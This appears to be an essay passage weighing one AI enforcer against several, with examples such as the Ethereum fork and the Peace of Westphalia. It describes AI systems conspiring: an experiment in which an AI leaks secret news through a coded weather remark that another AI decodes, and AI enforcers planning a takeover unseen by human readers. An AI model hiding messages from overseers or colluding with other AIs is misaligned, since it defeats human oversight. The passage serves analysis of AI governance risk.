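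Even if parties begin by sharing enforcement peacefully, one may later pull ahead, as Yudkowsky expected an aggressor to do sooner or later. According to *The polarity problem*, a natural first thought is that an AI with substantial control over the future would stop other AIs from gaining similar power. If so, only one enforcer would remain. The Foresight Institute's chapter *Welcome New Players* warns that voluntary cooperation can break down if one party becomes nearly as large as the rest of the world combined. A superintelligence might reach that size unnoticed by building factories underground or in space.

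One response is to let whoever leads in AI enforce the peace. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* expresses the hope that the first people with a superhuman AI will declare a global moratorium and use the AI to enforce it, and the fear that a sociopath will take control first.

Enforcers that don't fight each other might conspire. The Foresight Institute cites an experiment by De Witt and colleagues, who gave an AI bad inside news about Microsoft, told it to keep the news secret and allowed it to discuss the weather. When someone asked about investing in Microsoft, it mentioned clouds on the horizon. People found the remark cryptic, but a second AI decoded it and adjusted its investment advice. AI enforcers could plan a takeover in the same way, even while humans read every word. AIs that can inspect each other's code might also be able to trust each other's promises more than people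 can, which would help conspirators cooperate as much as it would help honest enforcers.

Large groups can also set aside their own rules openly. In 2016, hackers exploited a bug to take about $60 million from a fund on Ethereum, a network whose members jointly run programs and record who owns what. The network's founding principle was that code is law, and the code had allowed the withdrawals, but most members switched to a new version of the record that undid the theft. They were returning stolen money, but a majority could also override the rules for worse reasons. Members who objected could keep using the old version, whereas nobody could opt out of a shield with a monopoly of force.

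Whether sharing enforcement is safer depends mostly on how much damage one rogue enforcer can do, as with Forethought's idea of giving its watchmen different designs. If each enforcer has an independent 10% chance of turning on the people it protects, relying on one enforcer means a 10% chance of disaster. With five, the chance falls to about 0.9% if the rest keep control unless at least three turn, but it rises to about 41% if any one of them can destroy everybody.

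Sharing enforcement has a clear advantage when a mistake is survivable. If one of five enforcers misunderstands what counts as torture, the other four can overrule it, whereas nobody can correct a single enforcer. The Foresight text adds that a world government would attract people who want power for bad reasons, and that any good people who came to lead it would face blackmail attempts. It also cites the economist Robin Hanson's warning that such a government's suicide could become civilisation's. With several powers, the survivors could take over from one that had destroyed itself.

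Their historical example is the Peace of Westphalia of 1648, which they credit with preserving a balance among dozens of military powers for centuries before it collapsed. Europe survived the many wars between these states because none of their weapons could kill everyone.
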